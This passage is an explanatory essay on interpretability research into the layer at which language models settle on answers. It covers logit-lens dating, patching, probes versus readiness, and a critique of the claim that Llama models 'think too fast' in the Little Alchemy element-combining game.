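The other three models also have a jump, but more happens after it. The figures below are for CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the eventual answer at that layer |
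|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26% | 87% | 86% | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 24% | 63% | 80% | 1.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.36 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30% | 56% | 72% | 1.73 |

Llama's hard decision layer was 18 on three of the datasets, where its accuracy still rose by 14 to 17 points between that layer and the end. Its average rank at layer 18 on the MMLU-Pro questions was 1.97. Since a letter can be at most three places below first, some other letter must have led on at least 32% of the questions. In Llama, Mistral and Granite, then, the hard decision layer is where the change is steepest, not where the decision settles, and the two layers nearly coincide only in Qwen.

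This matters for the paper's practical suggestion that one could remove the layers above the jump, up to 44 per cent of them in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. On the paper's own figures, Llama would lose around 15 points on three of the four datasets. Unlike the ranks, the accuracy figures are a little unclear, since two of the table captions describe them as averages over the layers on each side of the jump and two others as values at the layer just before the jump and at the jump itself.

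Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on thousands of extra questions from each dataset. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved from 23 to 18, matching Llama's layer on the other datasets. The jump on SuperGPQA was only 12 points in the original model, so with 100 questions the original date may have been noisy. Offering three or five options instead of four didn't move the layer in either model. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that larger models decide at a shallower relative depth, but they tested only four models, each from a different developer, so the effect of size can't be separated from the models' other differences.

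*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* also reports a sharp change on multiple-choice tasks, from a "silent" phase, in which the model cannot yet predict the correct answer, to a "decisive" phase, in which the correct prediction appears. It is fairly safe to say that something changes abruptly past the middle of the stack in this format, but it is less clear what changes.

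### The option and its letter

When the letter C becomes readable at layer 25, the model may have picked the third option at that layer, or it may have picked it at an earlier layer and is now converting it into the letter it has to output.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal relabelled the options of one dataset, QASC, with roman numerals instead of letters. In Qwen the jump in accuracy stayed at layer 25 but shrank. With letters, accuracy rose from 31 to 70 per cent and ended at 72. With roman numerals, it rose from 27 to 57 and ended at 77. Qwen did at least as well on the relabelled questions, but it gained 20 percentage points after the supposed decision layer. New labels are unlikely to have made the science harder to work out, so the unfamiliar labels probably took more layers to produce, which would mean the curve had been measuring that step along with the choice.

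Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used patching to separate the two steps. They worked mainly with Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. In one simple task, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. They prepared versions of each question with the right answer in different positions, such as under A in one and B in another. They then ran the model on the first version and replaced the last token's vector with the corresponding vector from the second, after one layer at a time.

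Patching a layer below 24 left the model's answer as A, but patching layer 24 or a later one changed it to B. A single attention head in layer 24 caused most of this change. The logit lens gave a later date for the same behaviour, since the letters' scores rose most at layers 26 and 29. At layer 24 the last token's vector already contained the information the model needed to answer B, but the output matrix couldn't yet turn it into a high score for the letter.

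The gap was clearer with strange labels. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens first showed some probability going to A, B, C and D, none of which appeared as labels in the prompt. At layer 29 the model switched abruptly to the right set. Patching in a state from a prompt with the strange labels also reliably produced the new label only from layer 29. When Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the right answer in the same place but changed the labels from letters to numbers, layer 29 again mattered. They suggest that layer 24 supplies the answer's position in the list and layer 29 supplies the label at that position. A researcher who tracked only Q, Z, R and X would have dated the choice five layers too late.

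Layer 24 could also be too late a date for the decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the last token, so they measured when the answer reaches that token. The model may have computed the answer at an earlier token and then copied it to the last one.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied the tokens before the answer in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Each prompt contained a school science question and four lettered options, followed by "Answer: (". They trained separate probes to identify the winning option from the newline after the last option and from each token of the answer line. The winner was readable at the newline in the middle layers, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer-line tokens, it was hard to read until the later layers, where accuracy rose sharply.

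Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place, so that the second option might now be labelled D, and tested the probes without retraining them. At the newline, the probes failed to predict the new letter in any layer, but in the middle layers they predicted the option's position in the list well. In the late layers of the answer line, they predicted the new letter almost perfectly and the position poorly. Both models seem to select a position in the list first and convert it to a letter afterwards.

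In the collecting game, a "choice signal" for option B might stand for the second position in the list, the letter B, or the item that B offers. These could become readable at different layers and tokens, so an early date for one doesn't imply an early date for the others.

Looking up option labels can't explain every abrupt change. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, gave four open models 2,256 factual questions without option labels. The answers recurred across questions, as when several people are citizens of the same country. He averaged the internal states for all the questions that share an answer, then measured the share of questions whose state was closest to the average for their own answer. In every model this share jumped at a single layer, between 47 and 71 per cent of the way through. The jump could still be a step in which the model finds the word for something it has already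 identified.

### Collecting the options, then choosing

The letters become readable as a group before any one of them becomes the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues call their account "guess-then-refine". They found that later layers replace about 80 per cent of the very common words that are top predictions at Pythia 6.9B's first layer, and close to 100 per cent of the few first-layer guesses outside the hundred most common tokens.

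On multiple-choice questions, the model refines its prediction in two stages. In roughly the first half of the layers, the four valid letters rise to the top of a ranking of tens of thousands of tokens. The remaining layers determine which of the four ranks first. Gupta and colleagues date the boundary by the first layer at which the top four tokens are A, B, C and D. For a sentiment task, the equivalent is the first layer at which "positive" and "negative" are the top two. Their patching between the two tasks, which doesn't rely on the lens, put the boundary at about the same layer.

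A researcher could easily mistake the first stage for a decision. By the middle of the model, the letter A ranks very high and may even rank first. In Pythia, the option that led on average on multiple-choice questions kept changing from layer to layer, with a bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average up to the last layer.

A default like this can make an early choice signal look more predictive than it is. Suppose A leads at layer 16 on every question, and the model ends up answering A on 40 per cent of them. The reading at layer 16 then matches the final answer 40 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected from four options, although it contains no information about any particular question. The right baseline is the frequency of the model's most common final answer. It is even better to check whether the leading option at layer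 16 varies with the question.

The depth a model needs also depends on what it is writing. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the eventual token reached a given rank. Function words and punctuation reached it much earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers, because the rest is easier to predict once "New" is in the text. The pattern was similar when they measured the last time a token crossed the threshold instead of the first. These two measurements can differ because a token can cross the threshold, fall back and cross it again.

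### How long must a guess last?

Some researchers try to exclude temporary guesses by requiring a guess to persist for several layers. The effect is easiest to see in image-recognition networks, which are not transformers, but the rule works the same way in both.

*When Do Models Actually Decide?* (2026) covers three ResNets, with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Linear probes at twelve points in each network, numbered 0 to 11, predicted which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. An image counts as decided at the first point where the prediction stays the same over the next $k$ points. If there is no such point, the rule assigns the image to point 11.

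| Network | Mean decision point, $k=1$ | Never stable, $k=1$ | Mean decision point, $k=4$ | Never stable, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.1 | 1.1% | 10.0 | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 0.5% | 9.1 | 79.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2.6 | 0.3% | 9.0 | 77.2% |

The networks seem to decide in the first half under the loosest rule and near the end under the strictest. The late averages come mostly from images that never met the strict rule, not from later decisions, as the last column shows. In ResNet-50, 79 per cent of the images never met it and were assigned point 11 by default, which contributes $0.79 \times 11 \approx 8.7$ to the mean of 9.1. The 21 per cent that did meet it must therefore have an average decision point of about 2. The same calculation gives about 2.3 for ResNet-101 and 3.5 for ResNet-18.

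Part of the failure follows from the rule itself. With $k=4$, the rule requires the same guess at five points in a row. If an image's final guess first ranks highest at point 8 and stays there through point 11, the image settled at point 8 by the definition of the settling layer, but it doesn't meet the rule because the guess held for only four points.

The rule also counts a guess as a decision even if the guess later changes. With $k=2$, about 98 per cent of the ResNet-50 images "decided" at point 0 were assigned the wrong category there, compared with below 8 per cent of those decided at points 8 and 9. On average, the guess changed at between six and seven of the eleven steps and first matched the final guess only at about point 9. Stopping ResNet-50 as soon as a guess met the $k=2$ rule reduced its accuracy from 76 to 35 per cent.

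A stable early guess may reflect the probe more than the network. At point 0 the network has detected little more than edges and patches of colour, but the probe must still output one of 1,000 categories. If the features hardly change over the next two points, the probes there may well output the same category.

*When Do Models Actually Decide?* does not support a single answer to the question in its title. A useful report of a settling date would include the number of cases that never settled, and would require the stable guess to match the model's final answer.

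### Commitment

A settling layer depends on the readout, but *commitment* is meant to describe the model itself. A model is committed when later layers no longer change its choice in normal operation.

A model is committed at layer 24 only if its state there already favours one option and the remaining layers carry that preference to the output without reversing it. A fixed outcome isn't enough, because the weights and the prompt determine the output scores before layer 1 has run.

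The logit lens can date a decision too late. In Olmo, later layers didn't undo a change made at layer 24, but the answer letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. A readout can also date a decision too early, when it detects a default such as "positive" and the default happens to win. The best evidence combines a readout with patching. The readout shows which option leads at a given layer, and patching tests whether the state at that layer is enough to determine the answer when the later layers run as usual.

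Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, sets a stricter standard. He uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to a decision in early layers, particular attention heads carry it to the output, and no later layer reverses it even when it is wrong. He looked for this in two small models completing rhymed verse. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens showed rhyme words from layer 14 through the last. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers counted from 0, rhyme words appeared at layers 11 to 14 but were gone at layer 15, the last, so they never settled. Llama also did not rhyme reliably. Jacopin first took this as a sign that commitment needs more than 16 layers, but in a July 2026 revision he calls that a hypothesis because it rests on comparing two models.

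The same experiments show why the definition needs the words "in normal operation". Jacopin used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to switch off the units for the rhyme the model would naturally have chosen and to switch on a unit for another word. In Gemma, this worked best at the last layer, where it gave the new word, "black", a probability of 52 per cent. By then the model had presumably long been committed to another rhyme. If commitment meant that no intervention could change the choice, hardly any model would count as committed.

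These commitments also came late in the text, since the intervention worked best at the last token before the rhyme word. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme at the line break, before writing the line that ends with it. Jacopin first presented his result as a replication, but he reports in his revision that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in the two small models.

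### Available to a probe, ready for the model

A probe and the rest of the model may be able to use quite different information from the same vector. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what each could use at every layer, using short Python programs whose result is a single digit. They call an answer *available* when a linear probe can recover it from the last token's vector, and *ready* when the model's remaining layers can produce it from that vector without access to the program.

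The first half of the test is an ordinary probe with eleven possible outputs, the ten digits and "none of these". The extra class means that the probe doesn't have to name a digit when a layer contains no sign of one. For the second half, Chen and colleagues copy the last token's vector after layer $\ell$ into another run, whose prompt contains the question but not the program. They let the remaining layers finish and see which digit wins. The bare question already favours some digits, especially 1, so they first subtract the scores it produces without any copied vector:

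$$z_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{patched}} - z^{\text{question only}}$$

For example, a program might return 7. If the probe reads 7 from layer 5 onwards, but a copied vector produces 7 only from layer 16 onwards, the answer becomes available at layer 5 and ready at layer 16. Chen and colleagues call the stretch between those two layers "brewing".

In the study's main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, brewing lasted an average of 10.7 of the 28 layers, or 38 per cent of the depth. Dating the answer by the probe alone would therefore place it, on average, more than a third of the model's depth before the model could use it. Across 16 models, brewing took between 24 and 42 per cent of the depth.

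Both dates record the first success, so a lucky guess can make them too early. A probe that guesses among ten digits at every layer will eventually pick the right one by chance. Chen and colleagues' main findings held when they required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

The copied vector can also succeed before the probe. The probe succeeded no later than the copied vector in 74.2 per cent of programs, so in up to 25.8 per cent, the model's own layers could produce the digit before a linear probe could find it. This is possible because the remaining layers can carry out many non-linear steps, which a linear probe can't. The average gap of 10.7 layers doesn't reflect these cases, because Chen and colleagues date readiness by the first layer where *both* tests succeed, so the gap can never be negative.

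They then checked whether readiness carries over beyond the test that defines it. They copied vectors into a different, neutral prompt and let the model choose from its whole vocabulary instead of only the digits. With vectors from just below the ready layer, the model gave the right answer in 3 to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the type of program. With vectors from the ready layer, it did so in 20 to 44 per cent. More than half of the supposedly ready answers still failed, so readiness depends partly on what the model is asked to do with the vector.

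For some programs, the answer became available but never became ready, and the model got most of these wrong. Chen and colleagues took the vector from the layer where the probe had first succeeded and inserted it into the last few layers of the same run. This corrected 22 to 38 per cent of the failures in which the model had not formed a clear preference for any digit, and it left 84 to 100 per cent of previously correct answers intact. At least in the corrected cases, the probe had found information that the model could have used but didn't use without the intervention.

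The two dates can differ widely when functions call other functions. As the depth of the calls rose from one to three, the probe found the answer at about the same layer, but the share of programs whose answer became ready fell from about 79 to 40 per cent. The share whose answer became ready and was also correct fell from 61 to 2.5 per cent, a decline that the probe's onset would not have predicted.

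Chen and colleagues also compared programs that did the same calculation either with a loop or with every step written out. The answer became available at similar layers in both forms, but became ready less often when the steps were written out. For one type of program, they copied the feed-forward output of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the matching written-out version. This closed 83 per cent of the gap in the right answer's score, while copying an output from an unrelated program closed 30 per cent. The matching output corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, so these late layers account for much of the difference in score but a smaller part of the errors.

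Readiness in this sense is a demanding standard. In an ordinary run the program stays in the prompt, and the last token can keep reading from it in every later layer. A vector that fails once the program is gone may still work well in combination with that other information. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that kept the original prompt and blocked attention from the question to the program above a given layer. Its results closely tracked those of the main test, but it also removes access to the program, so it can't rule out this possibility. The layers between the two dates may already be using the answer, or parts of it, well before the vector could produce the digit by itself.

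## The element-combining game: uncertainty and choice early, long-term value late

Pan and colleagues based their "think too fast" claim on how language models play *Little Alchemy 2*, a video game in which the player combines elements two at a time to discover new ones. This task is more open-ended than answering multiple-choice questions or working out what a short program returns. They compared the models with human players, then looked inside two of the models for signals that might explain the difference. They posted the study in January 2025, revised it in May, and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

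### The game and its players

The player starts with water, fire, earth and air. Water and fire make steam. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and this path eventually leads to life and to human. The player keeps every discovery and can use it in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, which makes 259,560 possible pairs, including pairs of an element with itself. Only 3,452 of them, about one in 75, produce anything.

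The game gets harder as the inventory grows. A player with $n$ elements can try $n(n+1)/2$ pairs. The four starting elements give 10 pairs, all of which work, but a much smaller share of the 1,275 pairs from fifty elements do. The results usually make everyday sense, so a player who knows what the elements are can guess which pairs are worth trying.

The human data and both of the study's measures come from earlier work. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4,691,033 combinations that 29,493 people tried in the online game during three weeks of June 2019. The players received no pay or points for their discoveries.

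### Two reasons to pick an element

*Uncertainty* is the score $\sqrt{\log T/(t+1)}$ for an element that the player has used in $t$ of the $T$ trials so far. After 100 trials, an element used three times scores $\sqrt{4.61/4} \approx 1.07$, which is half the score of an element never used (2.15). $T$ is the same for every element on a given trial, so the score ranks elements only by how often the player has used them.

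Brändle and colleagues measure an element's *empowerment* by counting the distinct elements a player could make by combining it with anything else in the game. Human can produce 83 elements, including ninja and hacker, while alien can produce only UFO. The count covers only one combination, so it leaves out whatever the player could then make from ninja or hacker.

The two measures can favour different elements. If a player has used "human" three times and never used "alien", "alien" has twice the uncertainty, but "human" has 83 times the empowerment.

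A player who doesn't know the rules has to guess whether a pair will work and what it will produce. The empowerment of combining $A$ and $B$ is therefore an expected value:

$$E(A,B) = P(\text{success}) \cdot \sum_i P(\text{result} = i)\, E(e_i)$$

Here $E(e_i)$ is the empowerment of element $i$, and the sum runs over all the elements in the game. For example, a player might think life and clay have a 50 per cent chance of combining. If they do combine, the player expects an 80 per cent chance of human and a 20 per cent chance of alien. The pair is then worth $0.5 \times (0.8 \times 83 + 0.2 \times 1) = 33.3$. A pair that is certain to make an element leading to 20 others is worth only 20.

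Brändle and colleagues estimated the probabilities with two small neural networks. They trained the networks on part of the game's rules, using vectors that capture the meanings of the elements' names as input, and kept only the predictions for pairs outside the training data. The resulting values for individual elements had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values.

Pan and colleagues started from these values and updated them as the game went on. They raised the empowerment of both elements in a pair by a multiplicative factor when the pair produced something new, lowered it slightly when the pair failed, and left it unchanged when the player repeated a successful pair. An element's empowerment in their analysis therefore depends partly on its record in that game.

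In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulate groups playing the same game, but they handle failure differently from Pan and colleagues. If city and water fail to combine, the simulated players give that pair a value of zero and leave the values of city and water unchanged. Under Pan and colleagues' rule, the failure also makes city and water look slightly less promising in every other pair.

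### How people choose

Human players use both empowerment and uncertainty. Brändle and colleagues compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the same player could have chosen. In a regression on these comparisons, empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22. They add that their method can't fully distinguish uncertainty-guided choice from random choice.

They also tested whether people need to know what the elements are. In a simplified version with normal names and pictures, paid participants found 89 elements on average. Another version kept the same rules but used invented names such as "Froint" and scrambled pictures. Participants found 28 elements in that version, and empowerment no longer had a positive effect on their choices, but uncertainty did.

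Choosing by uncertainty alone helped little in simulations. Brändle and colleagues had several simple programs play 200 trials without repeating a pair. The program that chose by uncertainty did only slightly better than one that chose at random, and both did worse than people. A program that chose by empowerment did better than people, but it had access to the true rules.

### Scores over 500 trials

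Pan and colleagues gave each model 500 trials. On every trial, the prompt contained the rules, the current inventory and the history of earlier trials, and the model had to answer in the form "element + element". They ran five games at each of four temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They could not change it for OpenAI's o1, so it stayed at 1.

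| Player | Elements found, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Only o1 beat the human average. Pan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which did better than GPT-4o and the two Llama models and came close to the human level. Unlike the other three, o1 and R1 are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

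The human average isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. It is more impressive than it looks in one respect, because 90 per cent of the people stopped before 500 trials and the average player tried 158 combinations. But it is also flattered by the way trials were counted, since Brändle and colleagues had removed repeated combinations from the human data, whereas a model's repeats counted towards its 500 trials.

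The weaker models used many of their trials on pairs they had already tried. o1 mostly avoided such repeats and found more new pairs that worked. Raising the temperature made the non-reasoning models repeat pairs less often, but most of the new pairs that replaced these repeats produced nothing, and the models' scores improved only moderately.

### Near-zero weight on empowerment

To find out what the models based their choices on, Pan and colleagues recorded which of the available elements each model picked. They then fitted a regression that used an element's uncertainty, its empowerment and the trial number to predict whether the model would pick it. Unpicked elements always far outnumber picked ones, so they sampled at random to balance the two groups.

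The non-reasoning models gave empowerment a weight close to zero, far below the human weight, and their choices depended mainly on uncertainty. o1 gave both measures more weight than people did. Raising the temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but had no significant effect on the weight on empowerment ($p = 0.286$), which fits the finding that higher temperatures led to more new pairs but not better ones.

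The study finds the models short-sighted in that they tend to choose elements they have rarely used, and how much an element could lead to has almost no influence on the choice. Pan and colleagues describe uncertainty-driven play as bringing short-term gains but not supporting long-term success.

### What R1 writes before it chooses

Pan and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They describe GPT-4o's reasoning as significantly faster and less detailed. R1's was long and repeatedly revisited possible combinations and earlier trials, which they consider more thorough and more human-like.

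The paper reproduces R1's reasoning on trial 200, when R1 had found 48 elements. R1 first lists its inventory and looks for pairs it hasn't tried. It notes that plough and earth made field on trial 99 and that field and water failed on trial 100. It then considers continent, which it calls "a big element", but notes that continent and water failed too. It considers combining eruption with ash and blender with fruit, then notes that it has neither ash nor fruit. Near the end, after noting that village and water failed, it suggests that city and water might make a port or a harbour. It checks that it hasn't tried this pair and chooses it, but the combination fails.

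Pan and colleagues point out that only the last part of this text explains the choice, and that R1 considered but did not use "continent", which they count as a more empowering element. They call the process somewhat redundant. Across its games, R1 repeated itself less than the non-reasoning models did, but it tried more new pairs that failed than people or o1 did. Writing the reasoning out may still have helped, since all the layers have access to every conclusion in the text when the model produces the next token.

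### Scores from 2024 and early 2025

The scores come from old models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the tested versions of GPT-4o and o1 date from August and December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

Newer models can learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, though not reliably. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tests ten systems in two artificial worlds whose manuals are partly wrong. In one, a small programming language, an instruction to print 100 prints 127. Each system ran experiments of its own choosing over four rounds, then attempted 70 new tasks without running anything. In its best run on the programming language, Claude Opus 5 solved 3.8 per cent of tasks before exploring and 89.0 per cent afterwards. Its worst run ended at 49.0 per cent. Kimi K3's best and worst runs were 73 percentage points apart.

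People still have an advantage in some unfamiliar games. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the best human player reached a higher top score than any model or agent method tested. The agents also changed their approach less between attempts. In games with a fixed set-up, the average similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the three best human players. After a poor attempt, these players set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents.

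Neither benchmark measures empowerment, so we can't tell from them how much weight newer models give it. The layer results below come only from the two Llama models, because researchers can't record the activations of closed models such as GPT-4o and o1.

### Peaks at layers 1, 2 and 72

The low weight on empowerment could mean that the Llama models had no information about it, or that they had the information but didn't use it. To find out which, Pan and colleagues recorded the vectors of the elements in the model's inventory, the ones it could choose between, on every trial. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors for each layer.

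Each SAE has as many units as the model's vectors have entries, which is 8,192 for the 70B model and 4,096 for the 8B model. SAEs usually have many more units. Training minimized the usual reconstruction error plus a penalty on each unit's activity, weighted by the length of that unit's weight vector. Pan and colleagues set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, to one millionth because higher values made the reconstructions much worse. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the batch size was 256 for every layer of both models.

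They then searched each layer for the unit whose activity correlated most strongly with uncertainty, and did the same for empowerment. For choice, they fitted a logistic regression for each unit, using its activity to predict whether the model would pick an element. They then took the unit with the largest weight, $\beta$. The table gives the layer where each signal peaked.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | Strength in 70B | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
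|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Layer 1 (1% of depth) | $\beta = 1.08$ | Layer 15 (47%) |
| Uncertainty | Layer 2 (3%) | $r = 0.73$ | Layer 7 (22%) |
| Empowerment | Layer 72 (90%) | $r = 0.55$ | Layer 22 (69%) |

At its peak in the 70B model, a single unit accounts for about 53 per cent of the variation in uncertainty ($0.73^2$), and another accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in empowerment. The figure for choice is on a different scale, where a weight of 1.08 means that each increase of 1 in activity multiplies the odds that the model picks the element by about 2.9.

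Pan and colleagues describe layer 72 as a "middle layer", although only eight of the 80 layers come after it. In their abstract, they state more accurately that the model processes empowerment later than uncertainty and choice.

The paper presents the 8B results as a replication. Empowerment again peaks last, but the choice signal peaks almost halfway through the 8B model, eight layers after uncertainty. In the 70B model, the choice signal peaks in the first layer.

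So the 70B model does have information about empowerment, in a form that a single SAE unit can pick up. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model relies on uncertainty because uncertainty and choice are both strong in the first layers, so it may decide before it processes empowerment. They call this thinking too fast. In the results section they write that the pattern "may indicate" an early decision, but in the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings they state that the order of the signals causes premature decisions. The order alone can't establish this, but they also changed the activity of the units they had found.

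### Switching the units off

Pan and colleagues set one unit to zero while the model played, then repeated the regression on its choices. When they did this to the empowerment unit in the 70B model, the weight on empowerment, already low, fell further. They conclude that the unit causally affects how much the model uses empowerment.

Setting the 70B model's uncertainty unit to zero did far more damage. On most trials, the model then named at least one element that wasn't in its inventory, which left too few valid trials to fit the regression. Pan and colleagues infer that the early layer is essential for understanding the task and its history, so zeroing the unit impaired much more than the model's preference for rarely used elements.

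In the 8B model, setting the empowerment unit to zero hardly changed the regression weights and lowered the score only slightly. Setting the uncertainty unit to zero substantially reduced both the weight on uncertainty and the number of elements the model found.

They also tried to improve the 70B model's play by making the units stronger or weaker, but no setting helped. Even small changes to the uncertainty unit severely disrupted the game. Multiplying the empowerment unit by 1.5 left the score close to its original level, and the other factors they tried lowered it.

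Changing the prompt didn't produce a statistically significant improvement either. When Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, check its past attempts and look for elements that would open up new possibilities, it found 43 elements on average, compared with 35 in the main experiment ($p = 0.304$). With only about five games per condition, as in the main experiment, the test would detect only a large improvement. GPT-4o also kept repeating combinations.

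Because these attempts failed and R1 scored higher, Pan and colleagues conclude that the main limit on the non-reasoning models is probably their "infrastructure", which includes generating text one token at a time. They say the underlying cause of thinking too fast is still unclear, and they suggest training models explicitly to explore or giving them more room to reason.

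## Does an early choice signal explain short-sighted play? The argument by premises

Pan and colleagues explain the Llama models' neglect of empowerment by the order of the signals. In the 70B model, the choice was most readable at layer 1 and empowerment at layer 72. They don't set the explanation out step by step, but it depends on four premises:

1. The model makes its choice at the layer where the choice is most readable.
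2. It computes long-term value only in late layers.
3. Nothing it computes after making the choice can affect that choice.
4. This order is the reason the models explore poorly.

If the first three premises are true, long-term value arrives too late in a forward pass to matter. But something else could still cause the low scores, so the argument also needs the fourth premise.

### What the layer-1 signal predicts

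Pan and colleagues read the choice from activity at the name of each available element, which predicted whether the model would pick that element. They did not read it at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes its answer.

After one layer, the vector at the word "water" still mostly reflects the word's identity, which may be enough to predict choices. Suppose the model picks water on 30 per cent of the trials where it could, and grenade on 2 per cent. A unit that is active for "water" and inactive for "grenade" will predict the picks fairly well, even if its activity at "water" is identical on every trial. Such a unit reflects a general preference for water rather than a decision to use it on a given trial.

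The position of the words in the prompt limits how much more the signal could contain. In the methods section, Pan and colleagues say only that the vectors came from "each trial's available element in the choice set". They list the parts of the prompt as the rules, the current inventory and the trial history. If the parts came in that order and the vectors came from the inventory, the vectors couldn't contain anything about the history at any layer, because a token can't attend to later text. If the inventory also kept its order from trial to trial, with new discoveries at the end, the text before "water" would be the same on every trial, and so would the vector at "water" in each of the 80 layers.

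A unit could still correlate somewhat with uncertainty under those conditions if it separates water, fire, earth and air from the other words. These four are available from the first trial, so the model will usually have used them more than later discoveries, and their uncertainty will be low.

If the history came first, or if the vectors came from element names inside it, an early layer could hold a real tally of past uses. An attention head can pick out earlier copies of the same word, so a rough count by layer 2 is plausible. The models' choices depended mainly on uncertainty, so a unit that tracks uncertainty will also predict the choice. If both measurements reflected the same tally, we would expect them to peak at layers 1 and 2. The tally would be an input to the choice, which could come much later.

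There is also more than one choice whose timing has to be determined. The model writes the name of one element, then runs again to produce the second with the first already in the text. A signal in the prompt that predicts whether an element will be in the pair doesn't distinguish the first pick from the second.

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, show that words alone can influence a model's choices. They used bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average payoffs. The models explored less when the options had meaningful names, which improved their results if the names matched the rewards and made them much worse if the names were misleading.

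Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a model has settled on an answer when a probe can read that answer from its internal state. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. They read its state just before it first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate the model would name was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 23.4. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 18.6. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy in predicting it was 18 per cent sixteen tokens earlier and 86 per cent one token earlier.

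This doesn't always happen. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions in its thinking mode, Han and colleagues could read the final answer far better than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Their method suggests a check for the alchemy game. A researcher would take only the trials where water was available and compare the unit's activity when the model picked water with its activity when it didn't. If the unit reflected only a general preference for water, its activity would not differ.

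Pan and colleagues switched off the units for uncertainty and empowerment but not the choice unit, so they did not test whether the choice unit has any effect. Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that it does. Xun fitted probes to six sizes of the Pythia models at eight stages of training, then steered each model along the direction its probe had found. The probes were nearly perfect from the earliest stage. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, steering had no more effect than an equally large push in a random direction, and in four of the others it moved the answer the wrong way. Xun added only one direction at one layer, which is a mild intervention, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored the information altogether.

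Bianco and Shiller's pain and pleasure experiments on Gemma also show a gap between an early signal and the output. The activity correlated most strongly with the model's output scores in the later layers they examined, at about 0.985.

The 8B model fits the first premise less well than the 70B model does. Its choice signal peaks at layer 15 of 32, and 47 per cent of the depth is hardly "too fast". The choice does come before empowerment in both models, by seven layers in the 8B model, and one could argue that the claim needs only this order. In a Qwen model, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also found that the ranking of multiple-choice answers settled well after the first layers, at layer 25, though they used a different readout at a different token. It would be odd for the 70B model to choose at 1 per cent of its depth if a smaller model of the same family chooses only nearly halfway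 through.

### A late peak can follow an early onset

The second premise, that the model computes long-term value only late, rests on the correlation's peak at layer 72. But the correlation could have been 0.50 at layer 10 and risen slowly to 0.55 over the next 62 layers. Pan and colleagues plot the best correlation at every layer, but they argue from where it peaks, while the premise depends on where it first appears.

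Much of the information about empowerment is probably available before the first layer. Brändle and colleagues' small networks could estimate empowerment well from the meanings of the elements' names. A language model's starting vectors also carry information about meaning, so a suitable probe might recover empowerment from them. A defender of the claim could fairly answer that the probe would then be computing empowerment, and that the late peak marks the point where the Llama model has computed it itself. A readout alone can't settle this, so one would have to change the early representation and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

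The choice and empowerment peaks also come from different measures. Pan and colleagues measured empowerment by a correlation, which stays the same if every activity is ten times smaller, and choice by a regression weight, which becomes ten times larger. Activities tend to be smaller in the first layers, because each layer adds to the vector and vectors usually get longer with depth. Unless the researchers rescaled the activities before fitting, this would make the largest weight more likely to appear in an early layer. It can't be the whole explanation, since the 8B model's largest weight is at layer 15, but it is a reason to repeat the choice analysis with a measure such as AUC.

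### The best of 8,192 noise units

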